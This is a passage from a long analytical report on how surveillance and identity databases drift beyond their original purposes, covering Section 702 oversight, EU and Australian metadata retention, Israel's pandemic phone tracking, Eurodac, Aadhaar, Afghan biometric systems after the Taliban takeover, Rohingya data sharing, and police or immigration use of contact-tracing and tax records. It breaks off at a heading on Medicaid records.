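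According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, most of the improper searches found after the 2024 law were administrative mistakes such as typing errors. The office reviewed only one year and declined to predict that the improvement would last. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) puts compliance at 98.5% between April and November 2024. The board's staff wrote it without a vote by the board, which lacked a quorum. They also found that searches on sensitive subjects, such as politicians, journalists and religious groups, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. These searches need special approval and are not necessarily improper, but the increase is not visible in the total for all searches.

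A more serious problem is that the figures leave out some searches. Analysts used filtering tools to find people in collected messages who had communicated with a foreign target. The Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for tighter limits, argues that these were in effect searches for Americans, and that the FBI ran them in 2024 without the required approvals or audits. If so, some of the apparent fall to 5,518 came from leaving these searches out of the count. The number of uncounted searches is unknown, so the government cannot apply the 98.5% rate to all searches, and critics cannot show that misuse stayed high.

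The Justice Department shut down that tool, but the FBI, NSA and CIA went on to use similar ones, according to press reports that the Brennan Center for Justice cites. The American Prospect (2026) reports that the surveillance court renewed the programme for a year on 17 March 2026 but objected to such tools. The government appealed, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

### An expired law and continuing collection

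Section 702 expired in June 2026, but collection continued. The law allows this until the court's yearly authorisation runs out, and companies must still hand over messages (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The current authorisation lasts until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

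In November some members of Congress wanted to renew the law by adding it to the annual defence bill, before a new Congress arrived that was more likely to demand changes. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Representative Jim Himes, who supports renewal, predicting "a very different 702" if they waited. Senator Ron Wyden and other opponents want agents to obtain a warrant before searching for an American. A federal district court in New York has held that the Constitution requires one (Congressional Research Service, *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*), but agencies still search without warrants.

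Congress is debating this without a public version of the March ruling. The 2024 law gave the government 180 days to review important court opinions for release. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reports that the government missed that deadline in September. On 24 November the privacy group EPIC sued to obtain the opinion.

The agencies' case for Section 702 is much stronger than their case for Section 215 was. In 2025, 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing contained information the NSA had collected under Section 702. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff also credit the programme with helping to capture terrorists and stop cyber attacks, and say that searches for information about Americans helped avert threats to life. But the briefing figure covers the whole programme. The FBI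 can search only the data on about 3% of targets, or roughly 10,600 of 349,823 in 2025, and the disputed searches are a small part of that. Requiring a warrant to search for information about Americans would leave the collection on foreigners in place.

### Europe's retention laws

European governments mostly left metadata with phone and internet companies but told them how long to keep it. After bombings in Madrid and London, a 2006 EU directive made these companies store metadata on all customers for between six months and two years, including old records they would otherwise have deleted, so that police could use it against serious crime.

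The EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive in April 2014, in a case brought by the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland and others. The court objected that the directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to crime, and did not require a court or independent body to approve access. The ruling removed the EU's obligation but left national retention laws in force. The day after the ruling, the Swedish phone company Tele2 told the Swedish regulator that it would stop storing the data, and the regulator later ordered it to resume. In 2016 the Court of Justice sided with Tele2 and held that member states could not require general retention to fight crime.

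Governments kept asking for exceptions, and the court granted some. In 2020 it allowed general retention for a limited time when a country faces a genuine and serious threat to national security. France has since renewed its order every year on the ground that such a threat persists, so the temporary exception has become routine. The directive had been limited to serious crime, but in 2024 the court also let a French agency use stored internet addresses to identify people suspected of illegal downloading, provided it keeps those addresses strictly separate from other data.

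Police say an internet address may be their only lead in cases such as online child abuse, and that it is useless if the internet company has already deleted its records. The evidence that retaining everyone's data solves more crimes is weaker. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down the national retention law in 2010, and the Max Planck Institute for criminal law found no clear fall afterwards in the share of crimes the police solved. That test would have missed a small effect, or a large one confined to online offences. In 2025 Germany's new coalition agreed to make companies keep internet addresses for three months, and the European Commission began work on possible new EU-wide rules. Keeping only internet addresses would reveal less than the 2006 system did, because addresses do not show whom a person called.

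### Australia's list of agencies

Australia passed a law in 2015 that makes companies store metadata for two years. Before then, about 80 bodies could request phone records. The government promised to limit access to a short list, and the law named about 20 police, anti-corruption and similar agencies.

An older telecommunications statute still let companies disclose records when another law required or authorised it. Local councils and other regulators not on the short list requested phone records under their own powers to demand documents. These requests did not appear in the official yearly figures. Communications Alliance, the industry's trade body, later told a parliamentary committee that more than 80 unlisted bodies had asked for metadata. In 2020 the committee recommended closing this gap.

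The law also required police to get a special warrant before looking through a journalist's records to find a source. In April 2017 the Australian Federal Police admitted that an officer had done so without one, and said the officer had not known about the requirement. The force's own review found the breach, which suggests that its internal checks worked, but only after the officer had seen the records.

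### Israel's phone tracking

Since 2002, the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, had used a secret system known as "the Tool" to gather metadata on phones across the country for counter-terrorism. In March 2020 the government ordered the agency to find people who had been near anyone infected with COVID-19. The health ministry then texted those people to tell them to quarantine. Because the system already existed, the government needed only emergency regulations to give it a new task, and it issued them overnight without a parliamentary vote.

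The government argued that human contact tracers were too few and too slow, which was a serious argument in the first weeks of a pandemic, with no vaccine and little testing. The health ministry credited the Tool with finding thousands of infected people. Israel's Supreme Court allowed the tracking briefly, then ruled in April 2020 that it could continue only if parliament began legislating. The Shin Bet's own director, Nadav Argaman, advised against carrying on, and the tracking stopped in June. Parliament authorised it again in July as infections rose.

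Antenna records were accurate enough to show that a suspect was in a certain district, but they were poorly suited to measuring a distance of two metres. They also could not show whether a wall separated two people, or which floor of a building they were on. When mass alerts resumed that summer, many people protested that they had been at home alone, and the health ministry accepted over half of the appeals it considered. In October 2020 the State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, reported that 3.5% of the contacts found by the Shin Bet later tested positive, compared with 24% of those found by human tracers. The Tool therefore quarantined about 29 people for each infected person it found, while human tracers quarantined about four. The comparison somewhat favours human tracers, because patients name relatives and friends, who are more likely to catch the virus than a stranger on a bus.

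In March 2021 Israel's Supreme Court limited the tracking to patients who refused to cooperate with human tracers. The government revived it that November for the Omicron variant and dropped it within days. Israel also had a voluntary contact-tracing app, which recorded locations on the user's phone.

### Which controls reduced misuse

The FBI's internal auditors, who provide the best measurements, found that 82% of sampled searches complied with the rules before the changes of 2021 and 96% afterwards. The number of searches also fell steeply. Written reasons and extra training, introduced in 2019, had not achieved this on their own. Requiring staff to opt in to searching Section 702 data and to get a lawyer's approval for large batches probably mattered more, since both stopped mistakes before they happened. The FBI introduced these measures close together, so nobody can say how much each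 contributed.

Fewer searches can also mean that agents are afraid to make legitimate ones. Several officials told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that they worried staff were now missing threats.

Courts were better at stopping a practice they knew about than at discovering one. The American surveillance court learned of the alert list nearly three years late, when the government reported it. European judges ruled on data retention for a decade while several governments continued it. The Israeli court acted within weeks, partly because the government had announced the tracking publicly.

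Published counts let outsiders see how the FBI's searches rose and fell, but the counts are complete only if the definition of a search covers every way of looking someone up. They also cannot show whether activity has moved elsewhere. The FBI's searches fell by 87% between 2023 and 2025, while the number of Americans' identifiers that the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center approved or used to search message content doubled, from 3,755 to 7,724.

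Expiry dates gave Congress a reason to pass the reforms of 2015 and 2024, which it might otherwise have postponed. They have been less effective at ending programmes. The NSA abandoned its phone records system before Section 215 lapsed, and Section 702 collection has continued after the law authorising it expired.

Some of the bodies that detect misuse have grown weaker. The FBI's audit office has never been fully staffed, and it lost its director in 2025 as the bureau moved to merge it into another division. The oversight board lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed three of its members.

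## Biometric databases in asylum, welfare and war, 2000–2026

Since 2000, governments and aid agencies have fingerprinted asylum seekers, welfare claimants, soldiers and refugees, and often scanned their irises or faces as well. People who fear phone tracking can leave their phone at home, but they can't leave their fingerprints behind. Legislators later authorized new uses for some of these databases. Others could be obtained by a government or armed group that the people recorded in them feared.

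### How a biometric search works

To enrol someone in a biometric system, an official scans their finger, iris or face, and software reduces the image to a template, a numerical description of its distinctive features. In a fingerprint these are mainly the points where ridges end or fork. Two scans of the same finger are never identical, because people press harder or at a different angle. The software therefore calculates how similar two templates are, rather than requiring an exact match as it would with a password. It reports a match if the score passes a threshold the operator has set.

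A one-to-one check tests whether people are who they claim to be. For example, a woman collecting subsidised rice gives her identity number and touches a scanner, and the software compares her fingerprint with the template stored under that number. In a one-to-many search, the operator submits a print or photograph without a name, and the software compares it with every template in the database to find out whose it is. US immigration agents now run such searches on the faces of people they stop.

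One-to-one checks and one-to-many searches can use the same templates. An agency that has built a central database for one-to-one checks needs only search software and enough computing power to run one-to-many searches, and nobody has to enrol again. Many agencies already have the software because they use it to check for duplicate registrations at enrolment. A system that stores each template only on the holder's card can still confirm that the card belongs to the person presenting it, but it leaves no central database to search.

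Searching a whole database produces more false matches than a single check. If software wrongly matches two different people with probability f, a search of N templates for someone who is not among them produces N × f false matches on average. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^N. The table assumes that f is one in a million.

| Templates compared | Average false matches | Chance of at least one |
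|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 7,100,000 | 7.1 | 99.9% |

The database in the last row is about the size of Eurodac, the European Union's asylum database, at the end of 2025. Operators keep real error rates much lower than the one shown there by comparing all ten fingers, raising the threshold and having an expert check the result. A single smudged print from a crime scene gives both the software and the expert much less detail to compare.

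People cannot replace their fingerprints as they can a stolen bank card. In a 2018 dissent, summarised in the Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of Aadhaar Act*, the Indian judge D. Y. Chandrachud warned that a compromised biometric system stays compromised permanently. Engineers can scramble stored templates with a secret key and change the key after a theft, but this does not protect people from whoever now runs the database, who also has the key. In the occupied Netherlands, a forged identity card could get its holder through a street check, and a Rwandan survivor chewed up her card at a roadblock. Neither method would work against a scanner connected to a fingerprint database.

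### Eurodac from asylum claims to police searches

Under the EU's Dublin rules, one country is responsible for each asylum claim, often the one where the person first entered or applied. Officials therefore need to know whether another country has already registered an applicant. *Council Regulation (EC) No 2725/2000* (2000) set up Eurodac for this purpose alone and provided for member states to penalise any other use.

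The central database originally held each person's fingerprints, sex and reference number, and the dates and places of registration, but no names. A match showed officials only that another country had a file on the person, and they had to ask that country for more information. Once a country recognised someone as a refugee, the database blocked their fingerprints and reported no match. Legislators have since expanded the system twice.

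| | 2000 law | 2013 law | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use from | 2003 | July 2015 | 12 June 2026 |
| Purposes | Assigning asylum claims | Also police searches | Ten, including control of irregular immigration |
| Minimum age | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| Main data | Fingerprints, no names | Fingerprints, no names | Also face, name, birth date, nationality and travel document |
| Asylum applicants | Kept 10 years | Kept 10 years | Kept 10 years |
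| Irregular border crossers | Kept 2 years | Kept 18 months | Kept 5 years |
| People found staying illegally | Compared but not kept | Compared but not kept | Kept 5 years |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 603/2013* (2013) gave national police and Europol, the EU's police agency, access to the asylum fingerprint database. Its preamble called this "a change of the original purpose" and an interference with privacy. The regulation also allowed police to compare a print from a crime scene with the whole database, a kind of search that the asylum rules had never required.

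The law set strict conditions on police searches of Eurodac because, as the European Commission had argued, the database registers people with clean criminal records. Police needed a specific case of terrorism or serious crime, and reasonable grounds to think a search would substantially help. They first had to search their own fingerprint database, those of other member states and the EU's visa database. A separate verifying authority had to approve each request, though it could belong to the same organisation as the police unit and, in an emergency, could approve the request afterwards.

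This change was made more openly than most, since the European Parliament could have refused it. But asylum seekers had no vote, and many had given their prints under the earlier rules. The law professor Steve Peers notes in *Resistance is futile* (2024) that the 2013 law also unblocked the prints of recognised refugees. If a refugee and a citizen, neither with a criminal record, each left a fingerprint at a murder scene, police might be able to identify only the refugee.

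Police have rarely used their access to Eurodac. According to a factsheet by eu-LISA (2026), the EU agency that runs the system, they made 1,103 searches in 2025, 741 by Europol and 362 by national police. These were less than 0.1% of the system's traffic. The conditions on their access probably help keep the number low, though crime scenes may also seldom yield a print worth checking against Eurodac. The count alone does not show how many searches solved a crime or led police to suspect the wrong person.

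### Eurodac as a tool of migration control

The 2024 law extended Eurodac well beyond asylum and policing. Its ten purposes also include controlling irregular immigration, identifying people staying illegally, supporting the EU's visa and travel-authorisation systems, and producing statistics. eu-LISA now calls Eurodac "a full asylum and migration management system".

In 2025, countries sent Eurodac 283,879 sets of fingerprints to check people found without permission to stay, about a quarter of all the data they submitted. Under the older laws, the system compared these prints with those of asylum applicants and did not keep them. Since June 2026, the same check has created a record that officials can search for five years.

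The European Commission justified fingerprinting children from the age of six as a way to trace their parents if families were separated. This is useful because a small child may not be able to give a surname or a home town. But the database keeps an applicant's prints for ten years unless the child becomes an EU citizen, so officials can use a six-year-old's record for the database's other purposes until the child is sixteen. Staff may not use force on children who refuse, but they may use "a proportionate degree of coercion", a distinction that Peers finds uncomfortable.

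Some earlier protections also became weaker. The 2013 law required a fingerprint expert to verify matches, while the 2024 law requires this only where necessary, for instance when the two records give different sexes. Police can now skip searching other fingerprint databases if the EU's new shared identity store shows that Eurodac has the person's data. Member states may also send data to a non-EU country to help identify someone they want to return there. They must not reveal that the person applied for asylum, but officials there might guess.

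Peers objects that the Commission never published an impact assessment for these changes, and that another EU database already handles returns. The Commission replies that returns take time and that deleting data early makes them harder. This argument is reasonable for people ordered to leave, but much weaker for border crossers who later receive a residence permit. The 2024 law keeps their prints, which the 2000 law required to be erased once they received the permit.

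The new system started on 12 June 2026. Eleven days earlier, only 11 of the 27 member states reported that they had fully set it up, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. The publication later reported that a technical fault disrupted service in several countries on the first day. Rules for people who receive temporary protection, the status the EU gave to Ukrainians in 2022, will apply only from June 2029, according to the Council of the European Union. They will not cover the Ukrainians protected under the 2022 decision.

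### Aadhaar from welfare to banks and telephones

India's Aadhaar programme, which began in 2009, gives residents a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. The government publicly justified it mainly as a welfare measure, because many poor Indians had no reliable proof of identity and fraudsters could claim benefits under several names. Parliament gave the programme a legal basis in 2016 with an act whose title refers to the "targeted delivery" of subsidies, benefits and services.

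Section 57 of the act extended Aadhaar well beyond welfare by letting companies and individuals use it to check identities. The government had passed the act as a money bill, a type of bill for taxes and spending that the upper house cannot reject. In 2017 new rules required banks to collect their customers' Aadhaar numbers, and the government wanted people to link their mobile numbers to Aadhaar. Police and other law enforcement agencies sought access to the records for national security, according to Fortune (2018).

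In September 2018 the Supreme Court upheld the act by four votes to one and allowed the government to require Aadhaar for welfare benefits and income tax. It struck down compulsory linking to bank accounts and phone numbers, companies' power to demand authentication under a private contract, and a clause that allowed disclosure for national security. It also cut the time authentication records could be kept from five years to six months. The court held that schools could not make Aadhaar a condition of basic education, because education is a right and not a state benefit.

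The majority thought the system's design would prevent mass surveillance. The authority that runs it collects limited data, does not record why someone is checking an identity, and keeps its information separate from other databases. These protections are useful but cover only the central system. A bank, a phone company and a welfare office that all store the number can still use it to link their files, as with the US Social Security number.

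Chandrachud, who dissented, would have struck down the whole programme. He objected to the money bill, the lack of informed consent, and the harm caused when a scanner fails to recognise someone. Worn fingerprints are common among manual labourers, who may depend on the benefits. By September 2026 India was handling about 100 million authentications a day, according to Business Today's *UIDAI launches new face authentication software development kit to ease Aadhaar access* (2026). At that volume, a 1% failure rate would mean about a million failed checks a day.

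### Aadhaar after the 2018 ruling

In 2019 parliament loosened the limits on private use, letting banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again if customers agreed. Rules issued in 2020 listed purposes for which the government could approve other uses, and in January 2025 the government opened these uses to private companies. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Notification of Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance* (2025), which announced the change, gave online shopping, travel, hospitality and health care as examples.

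A company must now apply to a government department and describe what it wants to do. The Aadhaar authority examines the application, and the ministry decides. This answers part of the court's objection, because access now has a basis in published rules and officials can refuse it. But the permitted purposes include promoting "ease of living", which could describe almost any convenient service, so officials have few grounds for refusal.

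In September 2026 the Aadhaar authority released software that lets approved banks and businesses run its face recognition themselves. The authority was preparing for 250 to 300 million authentications a day. Most would presumably be ordinary one-to-one checks, which customers may well prefer to queuing with photocopies. But as more businesses adopt Aadhaar, people without it will find it harder to refuse to enrol, even if their consent is legally voluntary.

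Indian schools show how a prohibited use can return in another form. Education authorities introduced a student identity number, APAAR, that links to Aadhaar, although the 2018 ruling had barred schools from demanding Aadhaar. In July 2026 the Supreme Court said it would direct the national school board to adopt an opt-out that a state high court had ordered, according to the Hindustan Times' *SC to direct CBSE to adopt Orissa HC’s opt-out safeguard* (2026). The government had accepted the high court's judgment, so the limit held, but only after people went to court again.

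Offices also accept Aadhaar as evidence of facts it cannot establish. Under the act, the number is not proof of citizenship or residence, and the authority added in 2023 that it is not proof of date of birth. Debayan Roy, in *Supreme Court seeks Centre, ECI response on plea*, reports on a June 2026 petition to stop officials from using it for these purposes, including voter registration. The petitioner is mainly concerned that immigrants could use Aadhaar to obtain other documents, not that the state knows too much about people. Both concerns lead to the same remedy, which is to use the number only to prove identity. The court has asked the government and the election commission to respond.

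### Afghanistan's databases before the Taliban returned

American troops in Afghanistan carried a handheld scanner called HIIDE, which recorded fingerprints, irises and faces. It supplied data to ABIS, a central database that the US Defense Department created in 2004 to identify people in Iraq and Afghanistan who might pose a security risk. Troops also enrolled people who applied for jobs on American bases or worked on American-funded projects. A military guide then told commanders to enrol everyone living in their area of operations.

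Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* (March 2022) reports that ABIS eventually held records on at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan. Citing the journalist Annie Jacobsen, it adds that the Pentagon aimed to enrol 80% of the population and eventually give the system to the Afghan government. The database had therefore grown far beyond security suspects while the Pentagon still owned it. It also listed suspects and employees together, which helped American troops keep enemies off their bases but would also help the Taliban find people who had worked there.

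The Afghan government also had its own databases, including the Afghan Personnel and Pay System (APPS), which held roughly half a million records on soldiers and police. An older police payroll recorded names, ranks and bank details. APPS also recorded home addresses, relatives, ethnicity, religion, and the names and addresses of two people who had vouched for each recruit. In early 2021 its managers integrated fingerprints and iris scans from another database, which officials used to keep criminals and Taliban infiltrators out of the security forces. This screening was sensible for a government at war, but a list of everyone who had passed it would be just as useful to the Taliban.

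The danger was foreseeable, because journalists had reported in 2016 and 2017 that Taliban fighters were stopping buses, using biometric scanners to identify members of the security forces, and killing them.

### What the Taliban seized and what they could read

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, early reports suggested they had gained full access to these systems. A Taliban commander said his unit was using American scanners to search the interior ministry's databases, including for journalists and human rights workers. He had a reason to exaggerate, since the claim alone could frighten people.

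A later investigation by MIT Technology Review, summarised in Biometric Update's *Greater threats identified for Afghanistan’s highly detailed biometric databases*, found that the captured scanners gave only limited access because most of the data was on secure remote servers. Even limited access could be dangerous. Two members of the US military told Human Rights Watch that each device could store at least several thousand profiles, including which American agency a person worked for. In a single district, that might cover most of the people the Taliban were looking for.

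The table separates what the Taliban captured from what they could probably use.

| System | Contents | What the Taliban captured | Evidence that they could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIIDE scanners | Thousands of profiles on each device | Some devices | One man recognised the device they used to scan him; access to stored profiles unproven |
| ABIS | At least 2.5 million people | Only copies on the scanners | None for the main database |
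| APPS | About half a million soldiers and police | Ministry buildings, perhaps without the servers | Contradictory |
| Supreme Court payroll | Judges' fingerprints, addresses and cars | Court headquarters | Judges' suspicions and a few cases |
| National identity database | Occupation, ethnicity, religion and biometrics | The ministry that ran it | Likely, but unconfirmed |

Accounts conflict on whether the Taliban had access to APPS. A former official told a journalist that they did, and a United Nations employee reasoned that a new government controls every government system. But a former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff had lost access a week before Kabul fell. The adviser had heard this from technology officers at both ministries and a senior employee of the company that managed APPS. They believed that the US government had removed the servers and blocked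 access.

The adviser's account is second-hand, but it comes from people who worked with the system and describes a specific event, so it seems stronger than the argument that the Taliban must have had access because they were now the government. The US government and the company could have settled the question, but neither gave Human Rights Watch a substantive answer. The organisation's headline finding that the Taliban "control" the systems therefore overstates the evidence for APPS.

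Even with the servers, the Taliban would have needed passwords, working software and people who understood the system. One source told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban had detained two senior employees of a company that maintained one of the databases to force the company to continue its work, but it refused. A court administrator said the Taliban had ordered him to hand over his password to a database of criminal cases. Staff who stay behind can therefore be forced to provide access to a system, as well as being harmed by it.

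### Documented cases in Afghanistan

In the clearest case, the Taliban detained a former military commander for 12 days in November 2021. They scanned his fingerprints and irises with a HIIDE device, which he recognised from his own training, and said they would kill him if it confirmed he had been in the military. They found no match and released him. His account shows that the Taliban used the equipment to look for former soldiers. It also suggests that they could not search all of the Afghan Personnel and Pay System (APPS) from that device, though his record might have been missing.

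Judges described more troubling but less certain cases. On the night the Taliban took one city, their fighters went to the home of a judge known for her work against domestic violence, and then to her mother's. The judge said only the Supreme Court's payroll system contained her mother's address. In Bamiyan province, the Taliban arrested another judge who was trying to renew his passport. Members of an online group for judges said his fingerprints had helped to identify him. Neighbours or colleagues could have identified either judge, so neither case proves that the Taliban could read the payroll.

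Human Rights Watch also documented the killing or enforced disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces between mid-August and the end of October 2021, but it did not show that biometric data led the Taliban to them. The former commander had seen fighters at checkpoints comparing people's faces and names with printed lists and photographs, which require no database. As in Rwanda, official records would have mattered most in identifying people far from home.

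Some Afghans had protected themselves years earlier by giving false information. A former deputy commander registered as a farmer for the national electronic identity card, and five of the six judges interviewed did not give their real occupation. These lies could save a person's life if the Taliban searched the identity database by profession, but not if that person's fingerprints were also in an army or court payroll, because a search could link the two records.

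These cases all date from the first months of Taliban rule, so they cannot show whether the Taliban later learned to use the databases better. A year after the takeover, people were still in hiding for fear of what the records might reveal, according to Context's *A year on, Afghans hide out fearing death by data*. Whether or not the Taliban can read the files, someone who believes a fingerprint will expose them may not dare to apply for a passport or take a job that requires identification.

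Human Rights Watch asked the US government, the European Union, the World Bank and several companies what they had done to protect the data. It received no substantive public answer, so it is unclear whether any of the systems had a plan for withdrawing or destroying the records, apart from the reported removal of the APPS servers.

### Sharing Rohingya refugees' data with Myanmar

More than 800,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled or were driven from Myanmar to Bangladesh after 2016. In 2018 Bangladesh and UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, jointly registered them. Staff recorded family details, places of origin, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans, and gave refugees a "Smart Card" that they needed for food, health care and other aid.

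Bangladesh also wanted the data so that it could return people to Myanmar. The two countries had agreed in November 2017 to arrange returns, and Myanmar wanted to check who had lived there before it would accept anyone. Between 2018 and 2021 Bangladesh sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names with biometric and other data, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). From 2019, the lists included thumbprint images and other information from the joint registration. Myanmar agreed to take back about 42,000 people.

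Of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed, 23 said nobody had told them before they registered that Myanmar might receive their data. The other said a UNHCR officer had asked him, but he had not dared to refuse because he needed the card. The refugees' receipts were in English, which only three of the 24 could read. One of those three discovered after leaving the registration centre that someone had, without asking him, ticked "yes" to sharing his data with Myanmar.

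Twenty-one of the refugees later found that Myanmar had approved them for return. All 21 hid in other camps because they feared Bangladesh would force them back, as it had done to Rohingya refugees in the 1970s and 1990s. Bangladesh had not forced anyone back from the camps by the time of the report, although one family said security forces had threatened to bulldoze their hut.

UNHCR denied wrongdoing. It said that staff had asked each refugee two separate questions, whether their data could be shared for aid and whether it could be shared with Myanmar. It said that most had agreed to both, and that those who refused still received a card. It also argued that the checks served the refugees' interests, because Myanmar had denied most Rohingya citizenship and papers, and a confirmed record of where they came from could support their right to return. UNHCR said its staff had monitored the effects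 and found no harm to refugees or their families. It conceded that a more thorough explanation might have helped in some cases.

The right to return was a serious reason to document where refugees had lived, but UNHCR did not have to collect that evidence at the same desk where they registered for food. Its handbook warns against linking registration for aid with registration for voluntary return, because people may think they must accept one to receive the other. UNHCR replied that the rule did not apply because checking whether someone may return is different from signing them up to go. That distinction would be hard to explain to frightened people waiting to register.

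A sample of 24 cannot show how many refugees gave informed consent, especially since most of those interviewed were on lists of people approved for return. Other evidence does not depend on the sample. The receipts were only in English, UNHCR acknowledged that it had not done a full data protection impact assessment, and its staff said they had not discussed specific risks with refugees before registering them. In November 2018 a UNHCR official told Reuters that the exercise was "not linked to repatriation", though the agency says Reuters quoted the remark selectively.

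UNHCR did not say how many people had refused to share their data, which would help to show whether refusal was a real option. The agency's account would be much more convincing if several thousand people had ticked "no" and still received cards. If almost nobody had ticked "no", it could mean that refugees supported the checks or that they did not know they could object.

Whether the sharing counts as drift depends on whose understanding of the mandate one uses. UNHCR and Bangladesh signed their data-sharing agreement in January 2018, months before the joint registration began, and UNHCR says checking eligibility for return was one of its purposes from the start. Most of the refugees interviewed thought they were registering for aid and being counted. A written mandate gives people little protection if they cannot read it, and the agreement remains unpublished. UNHCR said it could not release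 the text without Bangladesh's permission.

The military seized power in Myanmar in February 2021, after Bangladesh had sent most or all of the names. The man who had agreed to share his data had assumed that UNHCR would allow the sharing only once it was safe to go home. He told Human Rights Watch that he was especially worried now that the military controlled the government.

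## Health, tax and traffic records turned to policing, 2020–2026

In March 2020 Singapore launched TraceTogether, a phone app that used Bluetooth to record which phones had been nearby. If a user caught COVID-19, health officials could collect the phone's log and warn the user's contacts. Ministers promised that the data would be used only for contact tracing. By January 2021, 78% of residents were taking part, according to the news site Mothership (2021).

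### TraceTogether and Luca

That month a member of parliament asked whether the police could use the data in criminal investigations. In *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, Tan (2021), the junior home affairs minister, answered that the Criminal Procedure Code let the police obtain any data, including TraceTogether's. CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust* notes that the same power covered the national check-in system and a tracing device for migrant workers. The next day Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the app, told parliament that the police had already used its data once, in a murder case.

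The code was already in force when ministers made their promise, so the promise was wrong from the start. Balakrishnan said he had forgotten about the code. The opposition Workers' Party (2021) asked why nobody else in the government had spoken up for months.

Singapore's government admitted its error in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), by the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, and introduced an urgent bill. In February 2021 parliament passed the law, which lets police use the data only for seven categories of serious crime, such as murder, terrorism and kidnapping. It gave users more protection than the code had, but less than ministers had promised them when they signed up. When the government closed the system in 2023, it deleted all the data except the records in the murder case.

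Luca was a private German app for checking in at restaurants and events, and federal law let only health authorities read its encrypted data (The National, *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*, 2022). Police in Mainz nevertheless used it to look for witnesses to a death at a restaurant, and obtained data on 21 people (IAPP, *Police use COVID-19 tracking data to identify witnesses*, 2022). Prosecutors admitted that they had no legal basis and apologised. The state's data protection commissioner opened proceedings (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* ["After the collection and use of contact data from the Luca app by the public prosecutor"], 2022).

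The encryption did not protect the data, because the local health office could unlock it and cooperated with the police. Germany's official warning app offered better protection. It kept anonymous contact codes on users' phones, so no office had a list of names to hand over.

### Tax addresses for immigration enforcement

In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing data with one another, with the stated aim of stopping waste, fraud and abuse. Two of the largest transfers that followed sent data from tax and health records to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people.

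After the Watergate scandal exposed how presidents had used tax records against their enemies, the US Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing them with other agencies except under strict conditions. Immigrants without legal status also owe tax on their wages, and the IRS issues tax numbers to people who cannot get a Social Security number. When these immigrants file a return, they give the government their address.

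In April 2025 the IRS and ICE's parent department signed an agreement to share taxpayers' addresses. *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the acting head of the IRS resigned in protest. The government relied on an exception for criminal investigations unrelated to tax, because staying in the country after a final deportation order can be a crime. Under the exception, the requesting agency must supply the person's name and address, and the information may go only to staff "personally and directly engaged" in the case.

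In June 2025, ICE asked the IRS for the latest addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS supplied 47,289, or 3.7%. *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes the matching process. A program first checked that ICE's address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, which it treated as a postal code, so an entry reading "failed to provide" followed by an invented code could pass. If ICE had also supplied a tax or Social Security number, the program compared that number and the name with IRS records and released the address on file. Without such a number, the program required an exact match on name and address, and could reject someone because ICE had written "Street" and the IRS had "St".

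The IRS estimated that under 5% of the addresses it released, or at most about 2,360, answered requests in which ICE had given an incomplete or insufficient address. A federal judge counted about 42,695 violations, one for each address the IRS had released by matching numbers without first making the legally required check that ICE had given a real address.

Three lawsuits have challenged different parts of the arrangement. The table is based on the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026).

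| Case | Question | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos* | Is the agreement lawful as written? | Probably yes (appeals court in Washington, February 2026) |
| *Center for Taxpayer Rights* | Was the procedure that the IRS used lawful? | Probably not; further sharing blocked unless it strictly follows the statute (same appeals court, September 2026) |
| *Community Economic Development Center* | May ICE use the addresses it already has? | Not for now (Massachusetts district court, February 2026; appeal heard in October) |

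The first two rulings are compatible. The judges read the statute as allowing the IRS to release an address alone, even for large numbers of people, but only if the statute's conditions are met. The government had told the lower court that a single ICE employee received all the addresses. It argued that someone could be personally engaged in an investigation that begins with "a high-level view of agency data". That is hard to believe at this scale, because spending a minute on each of the 1.28 million names would take one employee over ten years of full-time work. At the October hearing in the Massachusetts case, the appeal judges suggested that the government's reading could expose nearly anyone's tax return, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

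Other safeguards had failed before anyone sued. TIGTA found that when ICE signed the agreement, it had not met the IRS's security standards or submitted a plan to fix the problems found in a 2023 review. The title of a second TIGTA report, *The IRS Cannot Readily Identify All Federal Tax Information Data-Sharing Agreements* (2026), describes a more basic weakness, since an agency cannot enforce conditions on transfers it has lost track of.

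### Medicaid records

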